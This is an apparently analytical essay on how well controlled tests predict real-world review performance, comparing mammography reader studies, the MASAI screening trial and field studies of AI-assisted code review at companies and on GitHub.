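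Chen and Howe review earlier studies with mixed results. In a baggage-screening task where 2 percent of images contained a target, researchers inserted short blocks in which 50 percent did, and gave feedback on those blocks. Misses fell, false alarms rose and *d′* stayed about the same. In later studies of professional airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, *d′* rose as well. But the effect of each block wore off after a few dozen images. Artificial targets also had to resemble the real ones to help. When the target could be any kind of tool, frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun.

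This last result matters for code review, where some kinds of problem are common and others are rare. In Tufano and colleagues' study, unaided developers reported almost eight issues in each small program, most of them probably about maintainability. If code reviewers resemble baggage screeners, frequently finding badly named variables won't keep them alert for the rare change that opens a security hole. To keep them alert for those, a company would have to insert artificial security holes and accept more false alarms about security.

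### From mammograms to code changes

A typical defect-detection test differs from code review at work in several ways, some of which raise the detection rate while others lower it.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the detection rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers expect bugs, and bugs are common | Higher | Experiments on medical images, baggage and identity documents |
| One file contains several bugs | Lower for each bug | Experiments on medical images and simple search tasks |
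| Files are short and self-contained | Higher | Partly measured in code review, through the effect of complexity |
| Reviewers don't know the project | Lower | Reasoning from what the task requires |
| A false alarm costs nothing | Higher | Reasoning from signal detection theory |
| A strict time limit applies | Depends on how much time people take at work | Reasoning only |

People who agree to review four short files for a study will suspect that the files contain bugs, even if researchers don't tell them so. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, they would have been right every time, because each program contained at least one planted defect. Nobody appears to have tested code reviewers on the same defects at different levels of prevalence, so it is unknown how much prevalence affects detection in code.

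Instructions can also narrow what people look for. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. The researchers had added a gorilla image to one set of scans, and only four radiologists reported it. At work, a code reviewer may consider design, comment wording and the next team's needs as well as bugs. A test participant told to find bugs can ignore everything else, which should help them find more bugs but could make them more likely to miss unexpected kinds of problem.

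Planting many defects in one program may lower the share that reviewers catch. Wolfe discusses evidence that people who find one target in an image become less likely to report another. Wolfe writes that the causes are probably mixed, though researchers once thought that people were simply satisfied and stopped looking. Finding a target can, for example, use up mental resources or direct attention towards similar targets. In a program with seven planted bugs, finding the first few could interfere with finding the rest, which seldom happens when a change has a single bug.

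Familiarity with the code and the consequences of raising an objection are even harder to reproduce in a test. A developer who has maintained a payment system for years may notice that a change breaks an old agreement with a bank, which a recruit to an experiment could not know about. But the recruit can raise a doubtful objection without delaying a release or annoying a colleague. In signal detection terms, the recruit may be worse at telling defects from sound code (lower discriminability) and also more willing to report a defect (a lower criterion). These differences push the detection rate in opposite directions, so they could cancel out, and the test could match the catch rate at work even though the reviewers differ in both respects.

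Even a small cue can change how people review code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Human developers had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

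Participants looked longer at a passage when it carried the label. The difference was about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, in a complex passage of 25 lines, but negligible in very short passages. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers treat as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. Twenty of the 32 participants still said they had applied the same approach and criteria to all the code, so their self-reports would not have revealed the label's effect on them.

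The label was highlighted, and it included both a claim about who wrote the code and the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, either as documentation or as a requirement to check the code against. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from using the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. The researchers also planted faults in the files but deliberately did not score whether participants found them, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The experiment is good evidence that a cue can change attention during code review, but it does not show whether the extra attention helps reviewers find more bugs.

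Knowing about the experiment can also act as a cue. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* acknowledges that people may behave differently in front of an eye tracker. It also reports that some participants admitted to reviewing changes from familiar or senior colleagues less thoroughly, a habit that an experiment with anonymous authors cannot capture. The direct comparisons of performance at work and in the laboratory come from mammography and disagree with each other, so there is no established correction for the effect of being watched.

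A software company could adapt Evans and colleagues' design to measure the difference between the test and work. Over several months, it could slip changes with mined defects, and an equal number of sound changes, into its normal review queue, with an automatic block on merging them. Only some reviews would come with AI comments. Later, the same reviewers would judge the same changes in an announced test. The company would record hits and false alarms in all four conditions (at work and in the test, with and without AI), so that it could separate discriminability from criterion and see whether the AI's benefit in the test also appears at work. Finding out whether the best scorers in the test are also the best reviewers at work would need many more cases per person.

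Inserted defects would be harder to hide in code review than in a hospital. A mammogram can carry a fictitious name, but a reviewer can ask the colleague who submitted a code change about it. Some developers would therefore have to submit the inserted changes and keep the secret. The company would also need many inserted defects. With 50 in each condition, a gap as wide as the radiologists' 18 points would only just be statistically significant, and researchers would need several times as many to detect a difference in the AI's benefit between test and work.

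## Do test scores predict who performs well at work?

A test can misstate the catch rate and still rank reviewers correctly. Suppose three reviewers find 90, 80 and 70 percent of the defects in a test but only 60, 50 and 40 percent at work. The test overstates each catch rate by 30 percentage points, but a manager who relied on it would still pick the best reviewer. If the same three had scored 40, 50 and 60 percent on a different test, their average would match their average at work, but the manager would pick the worst reviewer.

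A company that wants to estimate how many bugs will reach its customers needs a test that accurately predicts the share of bugs its reviewers catch at work. A test that overstates this share equally for two AI reviewers is still good enough for choosing between them, because it ranks them correctly. Breast-screening researchers have checked both accuracy and ranking by comparing radiologists' test results with their clinical records.

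### Level: the same readers or the same cases?

In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (2017), Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues gave each of 83 American radiologists one of four test sets of 109 mammograms, of which 15 or 30 showed cancer. About two years later, 48 of the radiologists took a fifth test set of 110 mammograms, of which 15 showed cancer. The researchers also had records of the radiologists' everyday screening work and of how clinics had originally judged the test mammograms.

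| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists on the five test sets | 72–83% | 62–69% |
| Original clinical readings of the same mammograms | 73–83% | 47–62% |
| The radiologists' everyday practice, average | 87% | 91% |

The mix of cases seems to explain most of the gap between the first and last rows, where radiologists score much lower in the test than in everyday practice. The test mammograms were harder than ordinary ones, and the clinics that first judged them had done no better than the radiologists in the test. Specificity was higher in the test than in the clinic, significantly so for the two sets with 30 cancers. However, this comparison mostly involves different people, since radiologists outside the study had made 80 percent of the original readings.

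Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, compared how the same readers judged the same mammograms at work and in a test. Ten expert readers in New South Wales, Australia, each reread 200 mammograms that they had judged in the previous five years. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught, ten that the reader had missed but colleagues had caught, 20 false alarms and 160 correct passes. Overall performance tended to be better in the test. The researchers suspect that sensitivity rose, although the differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant.

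The choice of cases alone could have produced such a rise in sensitivity. A set with ten cancers the reader caught and ten the reader missed fixes the reader's clinical sensitivity at 50 percent. If the reader has a 70 percent chance of catching each of these cancers on any given day, they will find about 14 of the 20 on a second reading, without any change in skill or effort. Some of the original misses were due to chance and would tend not to recur. Five other experts read one of the sets twice and had a median sensitivity of 70 percent both times, but this does not rule out the explanation, because nobody had chosen the cases based on those experts' earlier mistakes.

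Soh and colleagues also measured how similarly each reader rated the cases in the clinic and in the test. Their statistic, Kendall's *W*, was 0.72 or 0.73 when readers could see each woman's earlier mammograms, and 0.69 when they could not. For two readings, *W* equals (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the rank correlation between them, so unrelated ratings would score about 0.5 and a *W* of 0.72 corresponds to an *r* of only 0.44. However, the experts who read the same cases twice in the same laboratory reached just 0.77, an *r* of 0.54. Agreement between clinic and test was therefore fairly close to agreement between repeated laboratory readings.

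### Order: are the best scorers also the best at work?

Researchers correlate readers' test scores with their scores at work to find out whether the best readers in the test are also the best at work, because agreement about cases does not establish this. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores match perfectly, 0 means they have no relationship, and a negative value means readers who score higher on the test tend to do worse at work.

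Rutter and Taplin (1999), in *Assessing Mammographers' Accuracy*, studied 27 mammographers at a Seattle health insurer with its own clinics. They compared the mammographers' results on 113 test films, 30 of them from women with cancer, with their clinical decisions from 1990 to 1994. The correlation between test and clinical specificity was 0.41, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.16 to 0.62. They found no evidence of a correlation for sensitivity.

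Miglioretti and colleagues cite the sensitivity correlation as −0.18, but the minus sign is probably a misprint. The minus sign appears in the published version of the paper, reprinted in Rutter (2000), in *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques*, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.59. The 1999 manuscript gives the same interval but a correlation of +0.185. The positive value is near the middle of the interval, as we would expect for this kind of estimate, while the negative value is almost at the edge. Both values are compatible with no relationship.

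The published version also separates each mammographer's accuracy from their tendency to call films abnormal, much as signal detection theory separates discriminability from response criterion. The correlation between test and clinic was 0.21 for the tendency and −0.03 for accuracy. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the true correlation for accuracy could be as high as 0.45. But Rutter and Taplin think the specificity result came from stable habits of calling films abnormal, not from stable accuracy. A company could use a test like this to learn which of its reviewers are cautious and still not know which are accurate.

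Australian studies found stronger relationships, this time for sensitivity. *Does sensitivity measured from screening test-sets predict clinical performance?* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2014) tested 41 radiologists on 60 mammograms. Their sensitivity on the test correlated 0.44 with the number of cancers they detected per 10,000 readings at work, and 0.55 with the number of small invasive cancers. *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well with clinical audit* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 radiologists' results on 60 mammograms with two years of clinical records. Miglioretti and colleagues summarise the果 results as significant correlations between 0.30 and 0.57 for several measures, but none for test specificity. With 20 people, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the 0.30 is puzzling.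 Medical Xpress' *Test set performance indicators correlate well with clinical audit* (2015) quotes the researchers' warning about generalising test specificity to the clinic.

England's national screening programme provides a much larger sample. Each year its readers take part in PERFORMS, which tests them on a set of mammograms. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) compared 452 readers' test results with their screening records from 2013 to 2016. Cancer detection rate, recall rate and positive predictive value (another name for precision) each correlated positively with the equivalent measure on the test.

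At work, readers whom the test identified as outliers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for other readers. About 14 percent of the women the outliers recalled had cancer, compared with 17 percent for other readers. (The paper's abstract gives these figures as 0.14 and 0.17 percent, which cannot be right, because readers would have had to recall more women than they screened.) The test therefore identified a group that performed worse, although its members still found cancers at 91 percent of their colleagues' rate.

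A conference abstract by the same researchers covers almost the same number of readers, 447 (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019, *British Society of Breast Radiology*). The readers' AUCs on the test correlated 0.19 with their cancer detection rates at work. The correlation with their recall rates was −0.06 and not significant.

| Study | Readers | Test set | Correlation with performance at work |
|---|---|---|---|
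| Rutter and Taplin | 27 | 113 films, 30 with cancer | Specificity 0.41; no evidence for sensitivity |
| Soh and colleagues (2014) | 41 | 60 mammograms | Sensitivity with cancer detection rates, 0.44 to 0.55 |
| Soh and colleagues (2015) | 20 | 60 mammograms, 20 with cancer | Several measures, 0.30 to 0.57; none for test specificity |
| Miglioretti and colleagues | 83 | 109 or 110 mammograms, 15 or 30 with cancer | Sensitivity 0.15 and specificity 0.14, neither significant |
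| Chen and colleagues (2019) | 447 | PERFORMS | AUC with cancer detection rate, 0.19 |

The studies disagree about which test measure predicts performance at work, but small studies can easily disagree by chance. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 27 readers could plausibly report anything from about −0.1 to 0.6. A modest correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 would be compatible with most of the results in the table. Small studies also need a large correlation to reach statistical significance, so those that reach it tend to overestimate the true correlation. The English result, which is based on far more readers, is near the bottom of the range.

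A correlation of 0.3 is of little use for judging individuals. If both measures follow bell curves and we pick two readers at random, the one with the better test score will also have the better clinical record about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A weak test can still help decide who should get extra training, where a mistake does little harm, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who may keep working.

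### Did prevalence or difficulty matter?

Miglioretti and colleagues varied the number of cancers in their test sets and how hard the cancers were to see. Experts considered 33 percent of the cancers subtle in the harder sets and 13 percent in the easier ones. The table shows how strongly radiologists' results on each kind of set correlated with their results in practice. An asterisk marks a correlation significantly above zero.

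| Test sets | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cancers | 0.21 | 0.24* |
| 30 cancers | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Easier cancers | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Harder cancers | 0.13 | 0.26* |
| 15 cancers, mostly harder to see | 0.37* | 0.28* |

The test sets whose cancers were fewer and harder to detect predicted clinical performance best. When the researchers scored the tests against experts' opinions about whom to recall, instead of against who had cancer, the sensitivity correlation for these sets rose to 0.46.

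Difficulty should matter, because a cancer that every radiologist finds cannot help to rank them, just as a bug that every programmer finds adds the same point to everyone's score. The apparent benefit of low prevalence is harder to explain. Even the sets with 15 cancers were hardly realistic, with a prevalence of 14 percent compared with about 0.5 percent in the radiologists' practice. A set with 30 cancers should also measure a reader's sensitivity more precisely than a set with 15, which would raise the correlation rather than lower it.

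The pattern may be partly due to chance. The correlations of 0.21 and −0.13 come from 52 and 26 results, and by a rough calculation, random variation could easily produce a difference of that size. With experts' opinions as the answer key, the gap was wider (0.33 and −0.28) and harder to attribute to chance. However, more than half of the sensitivity results for the harder sets with 15 cancers came from the fifth set. Radiologists took that set after an earlier one, some of them after a training course, and the researchers compared it with a different period of clinical work. Any of these differences could have affected the correlation.

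### How chance weakens a correlation

The observed correlations understate how closely skill in the test matches skill at work, because luck affects both measures. A score's reliability is the share of its variation between people that comes from real differences between them. If all the variation is real, reliability is 1, and if it is all luck, reliability is 0. When the errors in the two measures are independent, the observed correlation is

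*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of test × reliability of record)

Unreliable measurement weakens the observed correlation between test scores and work performance, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Suppose skill in the test and skill at work have a true correlation of 0.8, the test has a reliability of 0.6, and the work record has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.39. Someone who saw only that figure might discard a test that measures very nearly the right skill.

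But a manager cannot use the 0.8 either, because it applies only to a perfectly reliable test, which doesn't exist. The manager wants to predict how someone will really perform from their actual test score. The calculation should therefore correct only for noise in the work record, which makes the test look worse than it is. The test's own unreliability is a real limitation, so it stays in the calculation, which gives 0.8 × √0.6 = 0.62.

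Clinical records can be very noisy. Rutter and Taplin's mammographers had seen an average of 15 cancers each over about four years at work. One had seen only a single cancer, so that person's recorded sensitivity could only have been 0 or 100 percent, and it was 100. Even with 15 cancers, a reader who truly catches 85 percent will have a recorded sensitivity that typically differs from 85 percent by about 9 percentage points, so two equally skilled readers could easily have quite different records.

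Records can also measure the wrong thing. Soh, Lee and colleagues, in *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science*, note that clinical audits may substitute the recall rate for specificity, though it does not always measure specificity accurately. Rutter and Taplin note that mammographers may send difficult cases to a particular colleague, whose record will then look worse than it should. The attenuation formula cannot correct for this, because the error is not random. If the most skilled readers receive the hardest cases, the observed correlation between test scores and work records could be negative even if the test ranks everyone correctly.

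A narrow range of skill lowers the reliability of readers' records, much as noise does. Suppose readers' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The reliability of the record is then 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5. Among colleagues whose true sensitivities vary half as much, it falls to 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2, although the records are no more error-prone than before. Rutter and Taplin suspect that this affected their study, because many of the mammographers worked together and discussed difficult cases every day.

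Attenuation does not fully explain every weak correlation. If the reliabilities in the example applied to Miglioretti and colleagues' correlation of 0.15 for sensitivity, the true correlation would still be only about 0.31. Researchers should therefore estimate reliability instead of assuming that it is low. For example, they can split the test into two halves, correlate people's scores on the two halves, and adjust the result for the shorter length. They can do the same with alternate months of a work record.

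### Ranking readers and measuring a gain

*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the highest correlations in this literature, but with the change in readers' performance rather than their rank. The study covered 41 Australian readers in the two years before and the two years after the year of their first test. Sensitivity on the test correlated 0.69 with the change in a reader's cancer detection rate at work. The correlation was −0.53 for specificity and close to zero (0.07) for the AUC.

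High sensitivity with low specificity suggests a willingness to recall, so the readers whose detection rates rose may have had a lower response criterion rather than a better ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. A reader whose detection rate rises is also not necessarily a good reader. The 28 who improved had started with a median of about 53 cancers per 10,000 readings, compared with about 62 for the 13 who got worse. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, since readers with an unlucky first period will usually do better in the second. The analysis also had no comparison group of readers who had not taken a test, so it cannot establish that the test caused the changes.

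As with coaching for an exam, a gain from AI on a test may not carry over to work, and these correlations cannot show whether it does. Suppose an AI's comments add 20 points to every reviewer's test score but do not raise anyone's catch rate at work. Adding the same number to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so the assisted scores would predict performance at work exactly as accurately as the unaided scores did, even though the AI did not improve that performance. Conversely, if all reviewers are equally skilled, a test cannot rank them but might still measure the average benefit of an AI very accurately.

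Researchers could test whether the gain carries over to work by randomly assigning AI comments to some of a company's ordinary code changes, without having to plant mined defects in its review queue. Independent experts would later examine a random sample of changes from both groups, without knowing which had come with comments, and record the defects the reviewers caught, the defects they missed and their false alarms. The researchers could then compare the gain at work with the same reviewers' gain in a test, as long as they used the same definition of a defect for both. Randomised trials of AI in breast screening measure the effect of AI at work, but they do not by themselves compare it with the effect in a test.

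Such an experiment would validate the test for only one tool. A company that wants to use the test to choose future tools needs to know whether tools that raise test scores more also improve performance at work more. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several tools and correlate the two gains. Each tool would count as one observation, however many reviewers took part, so with five tools even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant.

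It would be even harder to predict which reviewers benefit most from an AI. Each person's gain is the difference between two noisy scores, and subtracting them removes much of the real variation they share while leaving the noise from both. If the assisted and unaided scores are equally variable, each with a reliability of 0.6, and correlate 0.5 with each other, the reliability of the gain is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Even if a study measured the average gain well, a manager could learn almost nothing from it about who should have the tool.

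### The missing comparison in code review

None of the code-review experiments discussed so far compared participants' test scores with records of the defects that escaped their reviews at work. Tufano and colleagues, for example, scored developers on small programs but did not measure their performance on the job. Someone may have made this comparison elsewhere, but these experiments provide no estimate of how well a code reviewer's test score predicts performance at work. The correlations from mammography are not a substitute, because code reviewers differ in how well they know particular projects, and a test on unfamiliar code does not measure that knowledge.

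Software companies already keep much of the data needed to compare test scores with performance at work. They record who approved each change and can trace later fixes back to earlier changes, as Yang and colleagues did for CRBugBench.

The records would probably be noisier than those in breast screening. Suppose a programmer reviews 300 changes a year and 15 of them contain a serious defect. If the programmer catches nine and only four of the other six ever surface, that year's record shows four escaped defects. The number could easily have been two or six by luck. Several years of data would help, but the programmer's skill and the code itself would change in the meantime.

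Companies also rarely assign reviews at random. A change to the payment system may go to the person who knows it best, and that person may have more escaped defects than a colleague who reviews only changes to button colours. Random assignment among qualified reviewers would make the records comparable, at least for part of the work, and so would a second, independent review of a random sample of changes. In New South Wales, two people read every screening mammogram independently, so Soh and colleagues knew about cancers that a reader had missed without waiting for them to surface.

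## What do field studies show that controlled tests cannot?

A field study measures review during everyday work, where defects are rare and decisions have consequences. Breast screening has the longest history of such studies because radiologists had software that flagged possible defects long before most programmers did.

### Computer-aided detection in the clinic

In 1998 the FDA first approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms. This older technology highlights suspicious spots. Early reader studies had been promising, and Trieu, Lewis and colleagues describe a general consensus that CAD may raise cancer detection rates by up to 20 percent (*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, 2021). By 2002 Medicare, a US public insurer, paid for its use. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74 percent of mammograms, according to Taylor, Monga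 and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, 2023).

Results from clinical records were much less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues summarise two studies by Fenton and colleagues. In the first (2007), covering 1998 to 2002, radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD, as measured by ROC analysis. In the second (2011), radiologists using CAD recalled more women, which lowered specificity, but they did not catch a larger share of cancers. The invasive cancers they found were also no more favourable in size or stage.

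A later study by Lehman and colleagues (2015) covered 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. Trieu and colleagues report that sensitivity in that study was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, and specificity was 91.6 percent with CAD and 91.4 percent without it.

None of these studies assigned CAD at random. Clinics that bought it may have had different patients or less experienced radiologists, so the records do not establish that CAD made radiologists less accurate. But none of the studies found a large benefit, which should have been visible in so many mammograms.

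CAD's disappointing results may be partly due to the rarity of cancer in screening. Almost every mark there is a false alarm, so radiologists may learn to dismiss the marks. The marks may also have added little to what radiologists already knew. Trieu and colleagues cite a study in which CAD detected no cancers that the radiologist had missed.

CAD nevertheless kept spreading, and by 2016 radiologists used it for 92 percent of US screening mammograms. Wide adoption is therefore poor evidence that a tool improves review, especially when an insurer pays for the tool's use.

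### The MASAI trial

By 2023 the evidence for newer AI looked much like the early evidence for CAD. Taylor and colleagues describe a systematic review of 13 data sets in which radiologists with AI always outperformed radiologists alone, but all the results came from retrospective reader studies or simulations. Another review they cite found no prospective studies of AI's accuracy in screening practice.

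MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, has since provided much stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its main results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software rated each mammogram's risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

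The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are breast screening's equivalent of escaped defects, though the count includes only those that come to light.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
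| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. It also reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers, which is correct for the women in the trial but could easily be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

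The researchers designed the trial to test a more modest claim, that AI-supported screening was non-inferior. They defined this in advance as ruling out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 percent, and the result met this standard. Keeping interval cancers at about the same level with little more than half the reading is a considerable achievement, even though AI did not reduce them.

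The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but its meaning depends on which cancers the researchers could count. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. The figures in the table imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, which agrees with the university's figure of 29 percent more detected cancers.

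Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer surfaced later. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with. Unless chance produced the difference, around 65 cancers in the standard group went undetected during follow-up. Counting them would reduce that group's sensitivity from 74 to about 62 percent, so the AI may have raised sensitivity by more than the published figures suggest. But the next screening might have found some of these cancers in time, and others might never have harmed anyone.

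MASAI tested an entire screening procedure that combined risk scores, marks and fewer second readings, so it cannot show how much the marks helped an individual radiologist. However, it compared this procedure with reading by two radiologists, which is the harder standard that the FDA accepts for software meant as a second reader. Promising reader studies preceded both CAD's disappointing results and MASAI's success, which is a good reason to run field trials.

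### What happens to an AI's comments

Researchers studying code review rarely have an equivalent of interval cancers. They often count what developers do with an AI's comments instead.

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied three software projects at Beko, a home-appliance company that had installed a review bot based on GPT-4. They analysed 4,335 pull requests (code changes submitted for review), 1,568 of them from after the bot was introduced. The developers who wrote the code labelled 73.8 percent of 1,408 bot comments "resolved", meaning that they had made the suggested change, and another 21.3 percent "won't fix", meaning that the comment was wrong or impossible to implement.

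A resolved comment may have prevented a serious failure or only corrected a typo, and the human reviewer might have noticed the problem anyway. A developer can resolve a wrong comment by making the code worse. The percentage of comments resolved also excludes defects that the bot failed to mention, so a bot that makes one safe suggestion and misses ten bugs can score 100 percent.

The labels may also be unreliable. Company policy required developers to deal with every comment before closing a pull request, and choosing "resolved" was a quick way to do so. Cihan and colleagues counted 88 code updates between the bot's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after human comments, compared with about 1,040 resolved comments. One update can address several comments, and the counts of updates and comments may not cover exactly the same pull requests. Still, they acknowledge that some developers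 may have chosen "resolved" without changing anything.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* counts a suggestion as adopted if it reached the final program, instead of relying on the code author's word. Developers adopted 56.5 percent of human suggestions and 16.6 percent of those from AI agents. This measure is better evidence that someone acted on a suggestion, but it doesn't establish that the suggestion was right. Adopted AI suggestions were followed by larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human ones, which may reflect useful safety checks or unnecessary code.

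Low adoption is also hard to interpret. Between 85 and 87 percent of the review conversations started by an AI agent ended after its first comment. Developers may have judged most of those comments useless, or they may not have read them. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies developers' feedback to CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. Feedback can show whether developers found a comment helpful, but they can only respond to problems the AI raised.

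### Faster reviews and better reviews

AI reviewers are partly meant to save time, which is easy to measure. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from under six hours to more than eight, but the projects differed greatly.

| | Time to close, before and after the bot | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min | 0.14 → 0.29 |
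| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min | 0.31 → 0.28 |

Project 2 looks the most successful because its pull requests closed in about half the time, but human reviewers there also wrote almost 80 percent fewer comments. The bot may have already raised the simple points, or reviewers may have stopped looking for problems. One developer at Beko worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported any remaining issue. The catch rate would be very different in each case, but closing times and comment counts can't show which one occurred.

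The projects also changed in other ways. Cihan and colleagues mention that their data are centred on the summer, when holidays slow development. Anyone who compares one period with another attributes all such changes to the bot.

Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* by running randomised trials at Meta. When a human reviewer commented on some code, their AI tool drafted a fix for the code's author to accept or reject. The tool did not look for defects itself. In the first trial, which ran for five weeks in 2024, pull requests with AI fixes spent 5.5 percent longer in review than those without, and reviewers spent 6.7 percent longer looking at them. The researchers found that reviewers were checking the AI's fixes, although the fixes were meant to save the code authors' time.

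Meta then hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them. In a second trial, reviewers spent 1.2 percent longer on pull requests with AI fixes, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the slowdown had gone, which is plausible, but the trial was too imprecise to establish it. The reported p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 4 percent less time to 7 percent more, so a slowdown as large as the first one remained possible. To claim that the new design was safe, the researchers would have needed to choose a tolerable slowdown in advance and rule out anything larger, as the MASAI researchers did for interval cancers.

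Maddila and colleagues also compare test scores with performance at work, which few studies do. On a benchmark of 206 past comments, GPT-4o wrote exactly the same fix as the human author 59 percent of the time, compared with 63 and 68 percent for two models that Meta had trained on its own code. In everyday use, authors applied fixes for about 16 and 20 percent of the comments that the two Meta models could address, and for a smaller share with GPT-4o. The benchmark ranked the three models correctly but predicted very poorly how often authors would use their fixes. The correct ranking is only modest evidence for the benchmark, because it covers just three models and Meta introduced them at different times.

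### A million pull requests

Open-source projects allow much larger studies. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divided each project's history into a period before generative AI reviewers, a period with AIs that only commented on changes, and a period with AI agents, which can also consult the rest of the project and run tools.

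The efficiency measure was the number of days from submission to decision per thousand changed lines. Between the first period and the last, it fell by 2.5 from an initial 8.5 in projects that adopted AI gradually, and by 4.5 from 10.4 in projects that moved quickly to AI agents. Projects that had quickly adopted the earlier AI reviewers showed no significant change.

Dividing by size makes the measure sensitive to how much code people submit. If two changes each take two days, a 500-line change scores four days per thousand lines and a 1,000-line change scores two. In the two groups of projects that improved, reviews with AI agents tended to involve larger changes, so part of the gain may have come from bigger submissions. Some of the gain was probably real, because reviews that an agent started, or in which several agents took part, were also less likely to take more than two days, regardless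 of size.

The paper's other measure of quality is "review smells", habits that may make review less effective, such as reviewing more than 500 changed lines at once or taking more than two days to decide. In the two periods with AI reviewers, 69 to 76 percent of human-only reviews had at least one smell, compared with 78 to 94 percent for most kinds of review involving AI.

Most of this difference came from a single smell, "Review Buddies", which occurs when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. The researchers observed it in 16 percent of human-only reviews and in more than half of reviews with AI. They counted AI tools as reviewers, so a company that has one bot comment on every change will meet the definition almost automatically. Relying on one AI could narrow what reviewers notice, but the measure would rise whether or not this happens, even if the bot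 found every bug.

Zhong and colleagues report associations and do not claim that AI caused them. Their examples also show why a fast decision is hard to evaluate. In one review, an AI agent summarised a bug fix and the human replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then accepted the change. The AI saved the reviewer time if the fix was correct, but a defect escaped review if it wasn't, and the record would be the same in either case.

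Smaller field studies can observe reviewers more closely, though they don't necessarily measure defects either. At WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues had ten employees each review two real pull requests, one with upfront AI help and one with on-demand help. Four participants came from the team that owned the code. The researchers watched the reviews and interviewed participants afterwards, and found that preferences between the two modes depended partly on how well a reviewer knew the code. But they had chosen the pull requests in advance, did not include a review without AI, and did not count defects. Developers may prefer upfront comments because the comments improve reviews or because they make reviewing feel easier.

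### Counting later bug fixes

None of these field studies compared the number of escaped defects with and without an AI reviewer. Researchers have begun to do something similar for AI-written code by checking how often someone has to fix it afterwards.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines whether lenient review at one company let more defective AI-written code through. For each accepted pull request, the researchers checked whether its author submitted a bug fix to the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests than after others. Taken alone, the result suggests that the AI-written code had more bugs.

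The researchers then ran a placebo test, which repeats the comparison with an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect. They used new features, which people do not normally write to repair a defect. People who opened AI-labelled pull requests were also 4.8 percentage points more likely to submit a new feature within a week. The two increases did not differ significantly, so they had probably just been busier. A study of AI reviewers could use the same check, because teams that adopt them may also write more code.

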